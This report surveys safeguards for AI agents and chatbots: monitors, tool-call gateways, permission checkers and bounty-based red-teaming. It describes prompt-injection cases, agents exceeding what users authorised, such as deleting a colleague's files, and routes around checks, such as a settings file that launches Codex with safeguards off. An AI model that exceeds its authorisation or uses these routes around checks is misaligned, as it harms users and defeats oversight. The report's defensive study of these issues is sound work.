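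Sometimes the user should decide what to do with a flagged exchange. A separate OpenAI monitor checks GPT-6 Astra for actions that go beyond the user's instructions, such as deleting files without permission. When it detects a serious problem, it can pause the conversation, and in some products the user can then review the agent's actions and decide whether to resume. This makes sense when the user is the likely victim, but not for weapons questions, where the user may be the attacker.

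Suspending an account stops an attacker who would otherwise keep rewording requests, at least until the attacker opens another account. A single flag isn't enough to justify a suspension. If 0.05% of requests were flagged at random, a user who sent 2,000 requests in a year would have a 63% chance of at least one flag. A research chemist's chance would be higher. Patterns over time are better evidence, and OpenAI has automated systems that look for them across conversations. It may respond to a risky account by monitoring it more closely, blocking more strictly, inviting the user to apply for trusted access, or banning the account. A ban that comes days later doesn't reveal which request caused it. Businesses that build on OpenAI's models can attach an identifier to each end user's requests, so that OpenAI can act against one person without cutting off the whole business.

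### When the detector itself fails

A classifier can crash, time out or lose its network connection. The operator has to decide beforehand whether unchecked traffic then passes (failing open) or stops (failing closed).

Suppose a classifier that reads all traffic is unavailable for 0.1% of the time, or just under nine hours a year. If the service fails open, an attacker who notices can send requests without that check during those hours. An attacker may also be able to cause the failure, for instance with a prompt so long that the classifier times out. If the service fails closed, nobody gets an answer during the outage, and the service refuses about 0.1% of all requests over the year, twice the share that Anthropic's production system flagged.

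A cascade makes failing closed less disruptive. If the second stage is down but the probe still works, the service can stop only the 5.5% of exchanges that the probe would escalate. It could also send those exchanges to a fallback model, or let the probe decide alone with a higher threshold. Stopping the exchanges is clearly worth the annoyance if the filter covers nerve agents, but a filter for rude jokes can fail open.

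Some checks let traffic pass by design. OpenAI's monitor for unauthorised actions runs alongside the agent, which doesn't wait for a verdict. OpenAI acknowledges that harm can occur before the monitor intervenes. For some API requests, the monitor can send an alert but can't pause the conversation, because the requests carry no identifier that links them.

A detector that fails silently is harder to handle than one that crashes. If a developer forgets to retrain a probe for a new model, the probe may keep producing low scores, and the logs will look the same as when there is little to flag. An operator can guard against this by regularly sending known forbidden requests through the live system and checking that each detector flags them.

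Checking only the final result isn't enough, because one working layer can hide another's failure. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes an early version of OpenAI's model that, with the separate biology classifiers switched off, rarely refused requests on a test about evading biosecurity screening. Every version with the full safeguards refused them, so testing only the complete system would have missed the problem. After SecureBio reported it, OpenAI supplied an updated version that refused every request on that test.

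## Blocking tool calls

A tool call takes effect as soon as the software runs it, so the check has to come first. A call is easier to check than prose in one respect, because software can separately test each argument, such as an amount or an account number.

Tool calls are hard to check because the same call can be right or wrong depending on who authorised it. *Same Operation, Different Permission* (Jing, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tests this with scenarios that keep the operation fixed and change only the evidence of permission. For example, a refund is allowed while a delegation is in force and forbidden after it is withdrawn. Qwen3Guard checks for harmful content, which a refund doesn't contain, and it passed all 80 permitted requests and 72 of the 80 forbidden ones.

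### One refund, from the agent to a verdict

The shop's 200-euro limit stopped the fraudster's call for 4,000 euros. Suppose the fraudster plants a new line asking for 180 euros, and the agent calls `refund(order="10482", amount=180, account="DE-7731")`.

To block a tool call, a system must first intercept it. *AEGIS* (Yuan, Su and Zhao, 2026) describes an open-source layer that does this by modifying the libraries through which an agent communicates with its model. When the model's response contains a tool call, the modified library sends the tool's name and arguments to a separate gateway and suspends the agent until the gateway responds. The model can't skip this step, but a program that calls the tool without going through the library bypasses the layer.

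The gateway then extracts the arguments. Arguments can contain lists within lists, so an attacker may hide a harmful string too deep for a simple check to find. AEGIS collects up to 10,000 strings from as deep as 32 levels, and treats the call as suspicious if anything is left over. In tests, it found strings hidden 9 and 20 levels down, and it flagged a call with one at level 50 because the nesting went past its limit. It then matches the collected strings against 22 patterns for known attacks, such as database commands hidden in a query.

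The next check is schema validation. The refund tool's schema requires an order number, a positive amount and an account, so the software rejects a call with a negative amount or no order number. AEGIS policies use the same format, JSON Schema, which can also set limits such as a maximum of 200. The call for 180 euros passes validation.

Some policy rules need facts from outside the call. The shop might allow refunds to the account that paid for the order, block any refund above 200 euros, and send the rest for review. A database lookup shows that the customer paid for order 10482 from a different account, so this call goes to review.

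A classifier now reads the employee's request and the proposed call. The employee asked the agent to refund anyone who qualified, but didn't say whether a customer may redirect a refund to a new account. The classifier should therefore refer the call to a person, who can phone the customer. AEGIS has no classifier, so its rules alone determine which of three verdicts a call gets: allow, block or pending. While a call is pending, the agent is suspended and a reviewer has five minutes to decide.

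Yuan and colleagues tested AEGIS on 48 attacks and 500 harmless calls. It blocked every attack and wrongly flagged 6 harmless calls (1.2%), all of them database queries with an "OR" condition that resembled a known attack. The median delay was 8.3 milliseconds, which is negligible compared with the seconds a model takes to respond. But the attacks used documented techniques, mostly of kinds that AEGIS has patterns for, so the result is weak evidence that it would block new kinds of attack. Even for the kinds tested, blocking all 48 is consistent with a true miss rate of up to about 6%.

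### Permitted tools and limits on arguments

A shop can write fixed rules for its refund agent because it knows in advance what the agent should do. A general assistant may get a different task every hour, and rules loose enough to allow all of them would block very little. In *Progent* (Shi, He et al., 2025), a language model therefore writes new rules for each task, and ordinary software enforces them.

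A Progent rule specifies a tool and conditions on its arguments, and either allows or forbids matching calls. Progent applies "forbid" rules before "allow" rules and blocks any call that matches no rule. By default, the agent then gets a message explaining the block, so it can try something else.

The rules can change as the agent learns more. In one example, a user asks an agent to carry out the to-do list in an email from Alice. The tasks are to summarise recent emails and post the summary to the user's Slack, a workplace chat service. One of those emails contains a planted instruction to forward the whole inbox to an attacker.

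| Point in the task | Change to the rules | Type | Approval needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | Allow a search for Alice's email | Initial rules | No |
| Agent has read the to-do list | Also allow reading emails, looking up Slack details and sending Slack messages | Expansion | Yes |
| Agent has looked up the user's Slack name | Allow Slack messages only to that name | Narrowing | No |
| Agent has read the planted instruction | Proposed: also allow sending email | Expansion | Yes |

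The model that proposes the changes reads untrusted text, so the planted instruction might fool it too. Progent therefore has a solver, a program that settles logical questions exactly, classify each change. If A(P) is the set of calls that the old rules P allow, and A(P′) the set that the new rules P′ allow, the change is a narrowing when

A(P′) ⊆ A(P)

Progent automatically applies changes that narrow the rules, meaning that the new rules allow no call that the old ones block. Any other change is an expansion and needs approval, either from a person or from a setting chosen in advance. In Shi and colleagues' tests, only 6% of changes were expansions.

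The guarantee is only that permissions never grow without approval, so an attacker could still influence how they narrow. After the second step in the table, the agent may message anyone on Slack. If the attacker had tampered with the Slack lookup, the next change could have limited messages to their own name, and the solver would have accepted it because it narrowed the permissions.

Progent cut the share of successful attacks from 39.9% to 1.0% on AgentDojo, a standard test of prompt injection, and from 70.3% to 3.9% on another test, ASB. The agent still completed about as many ordinary tasks. In both tests Progent approved every expansion automatically, to imitate a careless user, so the low figures do not depend on the solver's guarantee. The initial rules alone cut the attack success rate on AgentDojo to 2.5%. When a person reviewed the rules and each expansion, no attacks succeeded.

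The March 2026 paper *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* criticises Progent for relying on a language model to filter out malicious instructions when it updates the rules.

The solver resolves this criticism only if somebody rejects the bad expansions. The same paper points out that Progent does nothing about attacks on the agent's text. Progent also cannot stop an attack that stays within the permitted calls, such as planted text that steers a booking agent towards the attacker's hotel.

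### Rules that depend on earlier calls

A limit on each call doesn't limit the total. A fraudster could still get 4,000 euros by asking for twenty refunds of 200 euros. To prevent this, the software has to keep a running total for each customer or account and check each new refund against it. Other rules that depend on earlier calls might forbid outgoing email once an agent has opened a confidential file, or require a backup before a deletion.

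*AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) presents a small language for writing such rules. Each rule has a trigger, a check and an enforcement. For example, one rule runs before any money transfer and asks the user to confirm if the recipient is not a verified family member. Other enforcements stop the agent, run a prescribed action, or have the model reconsider.

The check can use everything the agent has done so far. In one test, a simulated household robot plans to find a mug, fill it with water, pick it up, find a laptop and pour. The last command, "pour", would be harmless over a houseplant, and only the earlier steps show that the water will land on a laptop.

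Wang and colleagues gave a coding agent 750 risky instructions, and it tried to run 422 programs. Their rules flagged 333 of these, or 79%. Leaving out two categories in which the agent hadn't written the flaw raises the share to 91%, in line with the paper's claim of over 90%. Wang and colleagues judged 58 of the flagged programs harmless on inspection and let them run. They had written the rules from descriptions of the same risks, so the rules would probably catch less in unfamiliar code. Each check took about 3 milliseconds.

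Rules written by OpenAI's o1, a language model, caught 87% of the risky code in a similar test. Some rules covered only the sensitive files named in o1's examples and missed similar ones. Others were too broad. When told to prevent unsafe pouring, o1 wrote a rule that banned all pouring, including watering houseplants.

### Tracking where data came from

Provenance tracking labels each piece of data with its source. In the shop, the employee's request is trusted and the contents of the mailbox are not. When software copies or combines values, the result inherits the least trusted label. A rule can then require the account number in a refund to come from the order database, and block any number that came from an email, even if the software doesn't recognise the planted instruction as an attack.

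Once the model has read the fraudster's email, that email may influence anything it writes. A strict system would therefore label all the model's later output untrusted, which would leave the agent unable to do much.

Shi and colleagues describe several systems that track data in this way. CaMeL, from researchers at Google and ETH Zurich, works out the sequence of steps from the user's request alone, so text that the agent reads later can't change the plan. Microsoft's FIDES labels data for both trustworthiness and confidentiality and updates the labels as the agent works. CaMeL requires changes to the agent's architecture and makes the agent less useful, while FIDES needs somebody to label the data sources beforehand. A plan fixed in advance can also be too strict, as with Alice's to-do list, where the user wanted the agent to take its next steps from an email.

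### Fixed values, free text and code

Clever wording may persuade the model to issue a call, but it can't make 4,000 less than 200.

Some tool call arguments can be written in several ways. For example, the file path `reports/../secrets` leads to the folder `secrets`, so software has to resolve a path before comparing it with a list of allowed or blocked paths. The body of an email is free text, and so is a shell command, which tells the operating system to run programs. A rule that blocks the delete command `rm` won't stop a line of Python that deletes the same file.

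Permitting a tool that can run arbitrary code makes most other rules ineffective. Users often permit such tools to avoid constant approval requests. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen et al., 2026) reports that a sizable minority of OpenAI staff who used the company's coding agent, Codex, let it run any command beginning with "python". One settings file always allowed a command that starts a second copy of Codex with its safeguards off.

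The exact text of a command may not reveal what it does. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of `make clean && make`, which programmers use to remove old build files and rebuild a program. A file in the project defines what "clean" does, so the same command deletes the build files in one project and the source code and its history in another.

The Caper system runs each command before deciding whether to allow it. It saves a snapshot of the agent's isolated workspace, disables the network, and records which files the command changes, which secrets it reads and which connections it attempts. A language model compares these effects with the user's request. If the model rejects the command, Caper restores the snapshot.

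Wu and colleagues compared Caper with six other systems on 102 tasks in which a tool secretly destroyed files. Harm occurred in 7.8% of tasks with Caper and in 35.3% to 94.1% with the others. Caper blocked only 1.0% of matching tasks in which the tool was harmless. Caper was designed for hidden code, and its lead was smaller on a broader set of 682 tasks, where harm occurred in 6.7% of tasks with Caper and in 14.8% to 21.2% with the others. Caper also can't do a trial run of a real payment or email, because restoring a snapshot doesn't undo either.

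### How auto mode reviews an action

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, used to ask its user before running commands or changing files. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users approved 93% of these requests, often without paying close attention. In auto mode, a classifier makes most of these decisions instead. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), auto mode is the default on every plan from version 2.1.283. A downloaded project's settings file can't turn the checks off. If the file contains a setting to do so, the session starts with manual approval.

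Claude Code uses rules to decide the easy cases. It allows tools that only read or search, as well as edits inside the project folder, which the user can review and undo later. It suspends any permission broad enough to run arbitrary code, such as a rule that allows every Python command. The classifier reviews the rest, including shell commands, web requests and changes to files outside that folder.

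The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic removes the agent's explanations because the agent might mislead the classifier, for example by claiming that the user had already approved something. It also removes tool outputs, where planted instructions usually arrive. A separate detector scans those outputs and warns the agent if they look like an attack.

Anthropic found that adding the explanations and outputs to the classifier's input made it worse at catching actions that went beyond the user's wishes. The classifier missed the fewest when it saw only the tool calls, but it also blocked things that users had plainly requested.

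The classifier has two stages. The first answers yes or no in a single token and leans towards blocking. The second reasons through the case, but runs only if the first flags the call. The table gives Anthropic's figures for harmless calls by its own staff, real actions that went beyond what a user had authorised, and synthetic attempts to leak data.

| Stage | Harmless calls blocked (10,000) | Overstepping actions missed (52) | Data leaks missed (1,000) |
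|---|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The second stage removes nearly all the false alarms but lets more dangerous actions through. Even if only 0.4% of calls are wrongly blocked, a session of 200 calls has about a 55% chance of at least one wrongful block. The session therefore continues after a block. The agent receives the reason and looks for a safer approach, and Claude Code brings in the user only after three blocks in a row or twenty in total.

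The 17% miss rate is based on about nine misses, so the true rate could plausibly be from 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier correctly identified the action as dangerous but wrongly treated it as something the user had consented to. In one case, a user asked the agent to "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change), and the classifier treated this as permission to overwrite the project's history.

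People who checked every command carefully would do better than a classifier, but few people stay careful for long. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a study in which 1,053 paid testers each saw one clearly dangerous command among ordinary approval requests. The testers stopped it 13.6% of the time, while auto mode stopped 89% of the same commands. The testers' rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 requests. They weren't working on their own projects and had nothing to lose, so users are probably more careful with their own files than the study suggests, but the gap is still very large.

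Auto mode has also failed against a determined attacker. Willison (2026), a software developer, describes an attack by the security researcher Johann Rehberger in which the classifier let a malicious program start. Claude then detected the problem and tried to stop the program, but the classifier blocked the clean-up command. Willison and Rehberger both recommend running unattended agents in a sandbox with restricted network access.

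### OpenAI's Auto-review and Meta's LlamaFirewall

OpenAI's Codex runs in a sandbox, where it can work freely within set limits on files and network access. *Auto-review* keeps those limits in place and has a separate agent replace the user as reviewer only when Codex asks to go beyond them.

Trębacz and colleagues illustrate this with 10,000 actions inside OpenAI, of which 9,280 stayed within the sandbox. The reviewer approved 713 of the other 720 and denied 7. After the denials, Codex found a safer way in four cases and stopped to ask the user in three. On synthetic tests, the reviewer caught 90.3% of overstepping actions and 99.3% of actions prompted by planted instructions. The reviewer doesn't check actions inside the sandbox, where an agent can still delete the user's work. OpenAI's testers also managed to mislead it into approving commands, and Trębacz and colleagues don't expect such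 a system ever to give firm guarantees.

A test that Anthropic commissioned from Trajectory Labs compared Codex's Auto-review with Claude's auto mode on 72 prompt-injection scenarios, with ten attempts at each. Against GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, 19.03% of attacks succeeded with full access and 5.83% with Auto-review, so Auto-review stopped about two thirds of the attacks that would have worked. None succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode. But only 0.09% succeeded against Claude models with no checks, so nearly all of that resistance came from the models themselves, and the test can't show how much auto mode adds.

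Meta's LlamaFirewall, an open-source toolkit from 2025, focuses more on the text around an action. The Hacker News (2025) lists three parts: PromptGuard 2 detects jailbreaks and planted instructions, Agent Alignment Checks inspect the agent's reasoning for signs that someone has hijacked its goal, and CodeShield looks for insecure code. *AgentWall* (2026), which presents a competing tool, classifies LlamaFirewall mainly as an input and output filter and recommends adding a separate check on tool calls.

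Reading the agent's reasoning could reveal a hijacking before any harmful call, but it also exposes the checker to persuasion, which Anthropic tries to prevent. Shi and colleagues found PromptGuard 2 and two other injection detectors ineffective on AgentDojo because all three produced many false positives and false negatives.

### What the user authorised

*Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tests the permission checkers in Claude Code, Codex and Alibaba's Qwen Code on requests that leave out details. In one, a user asks an agent to delete old experiment files for a range of tickets, without saying whose files. The agent tries to delete a colleague's files too, and the checker approves the deletion.

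The researchers then added a sentence to each request stating which files, jobs or services the agent could touch, and had the checkers judge the same actions again.

| Checker | Forbidden actions approved, original request | Forbidden actions approved, scope stated | Permitted actions blocked, original request | Permitted actions blocked, scope stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 67% | 8% | 42% | 2% |
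| Codex | 92% | 20–26% | 10% | 3% |
| Qwen Code | 80% | 20% | 29% | 2% |

Of the 143 forbidden actions, 132 broke a rule that appeared neither in the request nor in anything the agent had read. The high miss rates were therefore due more to missing information than to poor judgement. They don't contradict Anthropic's 17%, which came from actions that employees had rejected or reviewers had flagged. The checkers were also inconsistent. In three rounds with the original requests, Claude Code's checker missed 13, 10 and 16 of the same 24 actions, whereas a rule would have given the same verdicts each time.

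A stronger model didn't solve the problem. With Claude Opus 5.5 as the checker, Claude Code missed 1 of the 24 actions, but only because the model refused to answer in the second stage and Claude Code treats a refusal as a block. On a separate set of 224 permitted actions, wrongful blocks rose from 23 to 134.

A checker can't enforce even clear permissions if it can't tell what a call will affect. For example, a command to cancel job 4417 doesn't identify the job's owner. Even when the scope of the permission was stated, checkers that saw no tool outputs approved 60% of forbidden cancellations, while those that saw the outputs approved 4%. This is a drawback of Anthropic's decision to hide tool outputs from its classifier. One compromise is to have trusted software look up the relevant facts. Anthropic now shows its classifier whether code is being uploaded to a public or private destination,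 and any unsaved changes that a command could discard.

Codex's checker had a different weakness, because it rates authorisation and risk separately. In one run with the scope stated, it approved 16 of 30 actions that it had rated as poorly authorised and medium-risk, usually because it judged that the damage would be small or reversible.

Models can judge well whether an action is permitted when they are given the policy and the evidence. In Jing and colleagues' test, gpt-oss-safeguard and a general model, Qwen3.5-27B, got all 160 cases right. On 1,215 requests from real access-control systems, Qwen3.5-27B was right 99.1% of the time, while gpt-oss-safeguard wrongly denied 174 of 767 permitted requests. When Jing and colleagues asked a smaller model for a structured review, it gave no usable verdict in about three quarters of cases. The software blocked those actions by default, without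 a judgement from the model, so a simple count of blocked attacks would make these failures look like successes.

Stating the scope helped the agents even more than it helped the checkers. When Yang and colleagues reran all 128 tasks on each product with the added sentences, no agent proposed a forbidden action. However, they took the sentences from the test's answer key, while a real user would have to think of the right limits before the agent starts.

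## Testing: thresholds, false alarms and red-teaming

Moving a threshold trades misses against false alarms, so a fair test fixes one error rate and then measures the other.

### Calibration on ordinary conversations

Cunningham and colleagues fixed the share of ordinary conversations that a detector may flag, usually at 0.1% of WildChat.

To calibrate a detector this way, a tester has it score, say, 100,000 conversations and sorts the scores. The tester sets the threshold just below the 100th-highest score, so the detector flags 100 conversations. The tester then runs the detector on a set of attacks and counts how many score below the threshold. Two detectors calibrated to the same rate should bother ordinary users about equally, so the one that misses fewer attacks is better.

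The sample has to be large, because with only 5,000 conversations the threshold would depend on the fifth highest score, and one or two odd conversations could move it a long way. The sample should also resemble the service's own traffic. Cunningham and colleagues calibrated two systems to a 0.1% refusal rate on WildChat, but on Anthropic's live traffic one refused 0.073% of requests and the other 0.038%. The two systems guarded different Claude models at different times, which may explain part of the gap, but an operator still can't assume that a rate measured on WildChat will hold on its own service.

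### Ten dangerous exchanges in ten million

Truly dangerous requests are so rare that even an excellent detector is wrong nearly every time it blocks something. Suppose a service handles 10 million exchanges, of which 10 are dangerous, and its detector has a recall of 95% and flags 0.05% of all traffic. The detector would flag 5,000 exchanges, at most 10 of them dangerous.

Exchanges blocked: 10,000,000 × 0.0005 = 5,000

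Dangerous exchanges blocked: 10 × 0.95 = 9.5

Of about 5,000 blocks, 9 or 10 are correct. If the detector flagged a tenth as often with the same recall, 98% of its blocks would still be wrong.

This can still be worthwhile, because a harmless exchange has about a 1 in 2,000 chance of being blocked, and one of the ten dangerous exchanges might have led to a mass poisoning. But a block is very weak evidence that the user meant harm.

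Testers have to supply their own attacks to measure a detector's recall, because dangerous exchanges are too rare in live traffic. With the same numbers, a reviewer who read 10,000 of the exchanges that the detector let through would have only about a 1% chance of finding a dangerous one, even if the detector had missed all ten.

### Fixed sets of attacks

The method that takes the least work is to collect attacks once and run every new version of the classifier on them. Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) gives such results for the classifiers the company was about to release with Claude Opus 4. An item counted as blocked if the classifiers stopped either the prompt or the reply.

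| Test set | Blocked |
|---|---|
| WMDP, questions on knowledge related to weapons | 64.6% |
| VCT, a test of practical virology | 72.3% |
| Material from Anthropic's own trial of planning a biological attack | 100% |
| 25 harmful biology questions, disguised with known jailbreaks (10,000 items) | 99.7% |

WMDP and VCT leave out the most dangerous material so that the tests are safe to share, and a classifier with a narrow target should let some of the rest through. The two low figures are therefore not failures. Readers need to know what a fixed test set contains to interpret a percentage measured on it.

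A developer can rerun a fixed set of attacks within hours to see if a change has broken something. But the attacks don't change when they are blocked, which particularly favours new classifiers. On attacks collected during a bounty for an early version, Anthropic's previous system blocked 93.1% and the release candidate 98.3%, but nobody in that bounty had been trying to get past the release candidate.

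Developers may also tune a classifier to the test without meaning to, and Cunningham and colleagues warn against relying on synthetic tests alone for this reason. Splitting the attacks by date helps. Anthropic took about 16,000 prompts from red-teaming, trained a classifier on variations of the earlier half and tested it on the later half. The attack success rate fell from 11% to 0.53%, but the false alarm rate on a set of graduate-level biology questions rose from 17.9% to 21.5%. Part of the gain may therefore have come from a stricter classifier, which calibration is meant to rule out.

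### Grading answers with a rubric

An attack that gets past a classifier may not produce a useful answer. The model may have misunderstood a disguised question or answered it vaguely. Testers therefore have to judge the answers, and they usually use a language model to do this when there are hundreds of thousands of attempts.

Sharma and colleagues first had a model without safeguards answer each forbidden question several times. Another model listed the details that recurred in those answers, and this list became the rubric. A grader then counted how many of the details appeared in each answer an attacker obtained. For a question about baking sourdough, the rubric might include the ratio of flour to water, the proving time and the oven temperature. If unguarded answers contain eight of the listed details on average, an answer with four reaches half that level and passes.

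In practice the pass mark can be far from half the average unguarded score. Anthropic published the marks for eight questions in a public challenge, and they ranged from 42% to 91% of that average. On the question with the 91% mark, an answer needed 4 points to pass, unguarded answers averaged 4.4, and successful jailbreaks averaged 4.8. Unguarded answers scored much higher than jailbreaks on the other seven questions, though Anthropic writes that they did so consistently. Most participants moved on as soon as they passed, so their scores don't show how much more they could have extracted.

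Some of the best attacks in Sharma and colleagues' first test asked for very long answers, which scored well because the grading rubric rewarded length. Others reworded the question until it sounded innocent. Sharma and colleagues treat both as exploiting the grader more than the classifiers. That is fair for the long answers but less so for the reworded questions, because an attacker who gets the right procedure under an innocent name still has what he wanted.

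A grader can also miss real successes. If an answer is encoded, the grader may not recognise the details unless another model decodes it first. The grader in Anthropic's public challenge was a model trained to refuse harmful requests. Anthropic found that it refused to grade about 1% of submissions overall and 10% on one question. Most participants resubmitted the refused answer. Anthropic estimates that regrading would have changed the outcome for 0.26% of all submissions.

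Such small error rates matter because real successes are rare. Suppose 10 of 100,000 attempts succeed and the grader wrongly passes 0.1% of the failures. It would report about 110 successes, of which 100 are false. Requiring one attack to work on several questions removes most of these chance errors. It doesn't help with systematic errors, such as when a disguise fools both the classifier and the grader. Those errors make the safeguard look better than it is.

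The standard for a successful attack also varies between tests. In the automated test where Sharma and colleagues' classifiers stopped over 95% of attacks, an answer could count as a success if it covered only a quarter of the usual topics, provided at least two of them were harmful. Their paid red-teamers had to cover half, so success rates from the two tests are not directly comparable.

### The first bounty

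Sharma and colleagues worked with HackerOne, a company that runs bounty programmes for security flaws, on the first large test of Constitutional Classifiers by human red-teamers. They invited 405 of 800 applicants and estimate that 183 took an active part, counting anyone who sent at least 15 queries and was blocked at least three times.

The participants had ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and could earn up to $15,000 for a jailbreak. They knew how the system was built. For most of the programme they also learned which of their answers had passed and could then resubmit once, which is more help than a real attacker would get. The central estimate of the time they spent, based on usage logs and their own reports, is 4,720 hours. The often-quoted 3,000 hours is the cautious end of the estimated range.

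The participants submitted 113 reports. None answered all ten questions with at least half the detail of the unguarded model's answers, although nine did so for more than six. No report matched the unguarded model's full level of detail on more than five questions, and the best participant reached six by combining several reports. Only four reports passed on the hardest question, compared with more than 30 on the easiest.

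Willison was disappointed that Anthropic had set a single universal jailbreak as the goal, since an attack that works on some of the questions would also show a worrying gap. The nine reports support his point. Sharma and colleagues reply in effect with a simple model, in which an attacker needs a detailed answer for every step of a long process and has a 60% chance of getting each one. For ten steps, the chance of getting them all is

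0.6¹⁰ ≈ 0.6%

This assumes that success on one step is independent of success on the next, but a trick that works on one question often works on similar ones. A trained chemist might also need help with only one or two steps. Anthropic acknowledges that its protection is weaker when a small amount of guidance is enough.

The success rates are easier to interpret alongside those for an unguarded model. Sharma and colleagues reran a random tenth of the prompts on several versions of the system.

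| System | Attempts that succeeded |
|---|---|
| Model without safeguards | about 16% |
| Model trained to refuse | about 14% |
| With an input classifier added | 2% |
| With input and output classifiers added | 0.5% |

Even the unguarded model gave a passing answer only about one time in six. Sharma and colleagues think this is because the attackers had changed the meaning of the questions to get them past the classifiers. The classifiers still made a large difference, but the 0.5% figure alone overstates it, because many of the attacks would have failed without them.

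The main weakness of this test is the prototype's high false alarm rate. It refused about 44% of traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service, which is too much for a commercial product. A later version, with a different constitution covering the same kinds of weapon, refused about 1.74%. This version did even better than the prototype on the sampled bounty prompts, but the red-teamers had not been attacking it.

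### The public challenge of February 2025

From 3 to 10 February 2025, Anthropic let the public attack a guarded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The challenge had eight questions about chemical weapons, and participants got automatic feedback on whether each answer was detailed enough.

According to Anthropic, 339 participants spent about 3,700 hours on more than 300,000 chat interactions. Nobody got through all eight questions in the first five days, but four participants did in the last two. Anthropic judged one of their methods a universal jailbreak. It judged another borderline because that participant had to feed the model parts of the answer to the last question. It paid the four a total of $55,000.

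Participants beat the classifiers in less than a week. Anthropic estimates that the four who finished the challenge each spent at least 33 hours on it, and 50 on average. These figures leave out everyone who failed, and they could not include slower successes because the challenge ended after a week. Participants spent a total of about 925 hours for each person who finished.

The grader made the challenge easier than a real attack. Participants needed at least 40 rounds of feedback on the sixth question alone, and even those with seven answers needed at least three more hours for the eighth. A real attacker has no grader and can check an answer only by trying it, which is slow and dangerous. Participants also benefited because Anthropic left the classifiers unchanged all week, whereas it could repair them in a live service. However, the classifiers it later deployed were smaller and designed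 for a lower false positive rate, so they may have been easier to beat than those in the challenge.

### What a standing bounty can show

A one-off test doesn't cover attacks that people invent afterwards, so Anthropic kept a bounty open after releasing Claude Opus 4, with payments of $1,500 to $26,000. Anthropic calculates that the top payment comes to $520 an hour if a good universal jailbreak takes a skilled person 50 hours.

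A bounty shows whether people willing to work for the reward can break the system and report how they did it. Someone who wants to use a jailbreak, or can sell it for more elsewhere, won't report it. Anthropic has outside firms watch black markets partly because a high price for jailbreaks there would suggest that its own payments were too low.

A bounty also gives the company known attacks for testing a monitor's recall (the share of attacks it catches), which can't be tested on live traffic. Anthropic planned to run its slower offline monitors on the bounty traffic to see whether they detected the people who had got past the real-time classifiers.

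How long each jailbreak stays usable matters as much as how often people find one. Anthropic expected a highly effective, publicly known universal jailbreak to be available on at most one day in every five to ten. This forecast depends on how quickly the company notices and fixes each jailbreak. In tests, building a new classifier took 30 to 40 minutes and evaluating it took one or two hours, but deploying it could take days.

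### Trial runs on live traffic

In a trial run, also called a shadow deployment, the classifier scores real exchanges without blocking any. This is the best way to estimate how often it would interrupt ordinary users. A trial run can't measure recall or show how users react to being blocked.

Cunningham and colleagues measured the 0.05% figure for their production system in a trial run on Claude Sonnet 4.5 in December 2025. For the three earlier systems, they counted actual refusals in the first week after launch. A user who gets a refusal may rephrase the question and get another, and a trial run doesn't count those extra refusals. This makes the difference between 0.05% and the previous system's 0.036% hard to interpret.

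Cunningham and colleagues' comparison with the first generation is more misleading. They set the production system's 0.05% refusal rate against "a refusal rate of 0.38%" from Sharma and colleagues, which suggests a more than sevenfold improvement. But the 0.38% was an increase in refusals, measured on only 5,000 conversations, and Anthropic noted at the time that it wasn't statistically significant. Cunningham and colleagues' own version of the older design refused 0.073% of live traffic, so the production system's rate was about a third lower.

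After launch, Anthropic also uses its offline monitors to estimate misses and false alarms, but the accuracy of those estimates depends on the accuracy of the monitors.

### Four later systems compared

Cunningham and colleagues tested four systems in similar bounties of eight questions each. They counted an attack as high-risk if more than five answers were at least half as detailed as those of an unguarded model.

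| System | High-risk vulnerabilities | Attempts | Reported discovery time | Live traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input and output classifiers | 13 | 695,000 | 27 hours (average of four universal jailbreaks) | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 100 hours (one universal jailbreak) | 0.038% |
| Cascade of two classifiers | 5 | 569,000 | 33 hours (average of all five) | 0.036% |
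| Probe, then probe and classifier | 1 | 198,000 | 30 hours (the only one) | 0.050% |

The discovery times can't be ranked against each other because they measure different things. The first two rows cover only attacks that answered all eight questions, while the last two cover all high-risk vulnerabilities. Cunningham and colleagues note that the production system had the longest minimum discovery time, at 30 hours. But a minimum tends to fall as more people find attacks, and this system had only one attack to measure.

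The production system also had the fewest vulnerabilities per attempt, but it had the fewest attempts as well. At the oldest system's rate, 198,000 attempts would produce

13 / 695,000 × 198,000 ≈ 3.7 vulnerabilities

If vulnerabilities turn up independently and at a constant rate, the chance of finding one or none is

e^(−3.7) × (1 + 3.7) ≈ 12%

So a system no better than the oldest would do this well about one time in eight. The oldest system's rate rests on 13 cases, and allowing for that uncertainty raises the chance to about 15%.

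The three newer systems all read the reply in the context of the prompt. Together they had 8 vulnerabilities in 993,000 attempts, compared with about 19 expected at the oldest system's rate. Chance would produce a gap this large less than 5% of the time, even allowing for uncertainty in the old rate. Classifiers that read the whole exchange are therefore probably harder to beat, but the counts are too small to rank the three newer systems.

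These calculations assume that only the classifiers changed, but for the last two systems, Cunningham and colleagues also replaced four of the eight questions. In the first bounty, the easiest question had yielded at least seven times as many successful reports as the hardest, so new questions could change the results as much as a new classifier. The researchers also raised the top payment to $35,000 and gave participants the old questions and rubrics for practice, which should have led to more vulnerabilities. They paid less for attacks that worked on only some questions, which may have reduced reports of attacks that answered six or seven.

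The number of attempts is also an imperfect measure of effort. Participants in the last two bounties no longer had to spend credits on their queries, which probably encouraged more casual attempts. A script that sends thousands of poor prompts lowers the number of vulnerabilities found per attempt without making the system safer.

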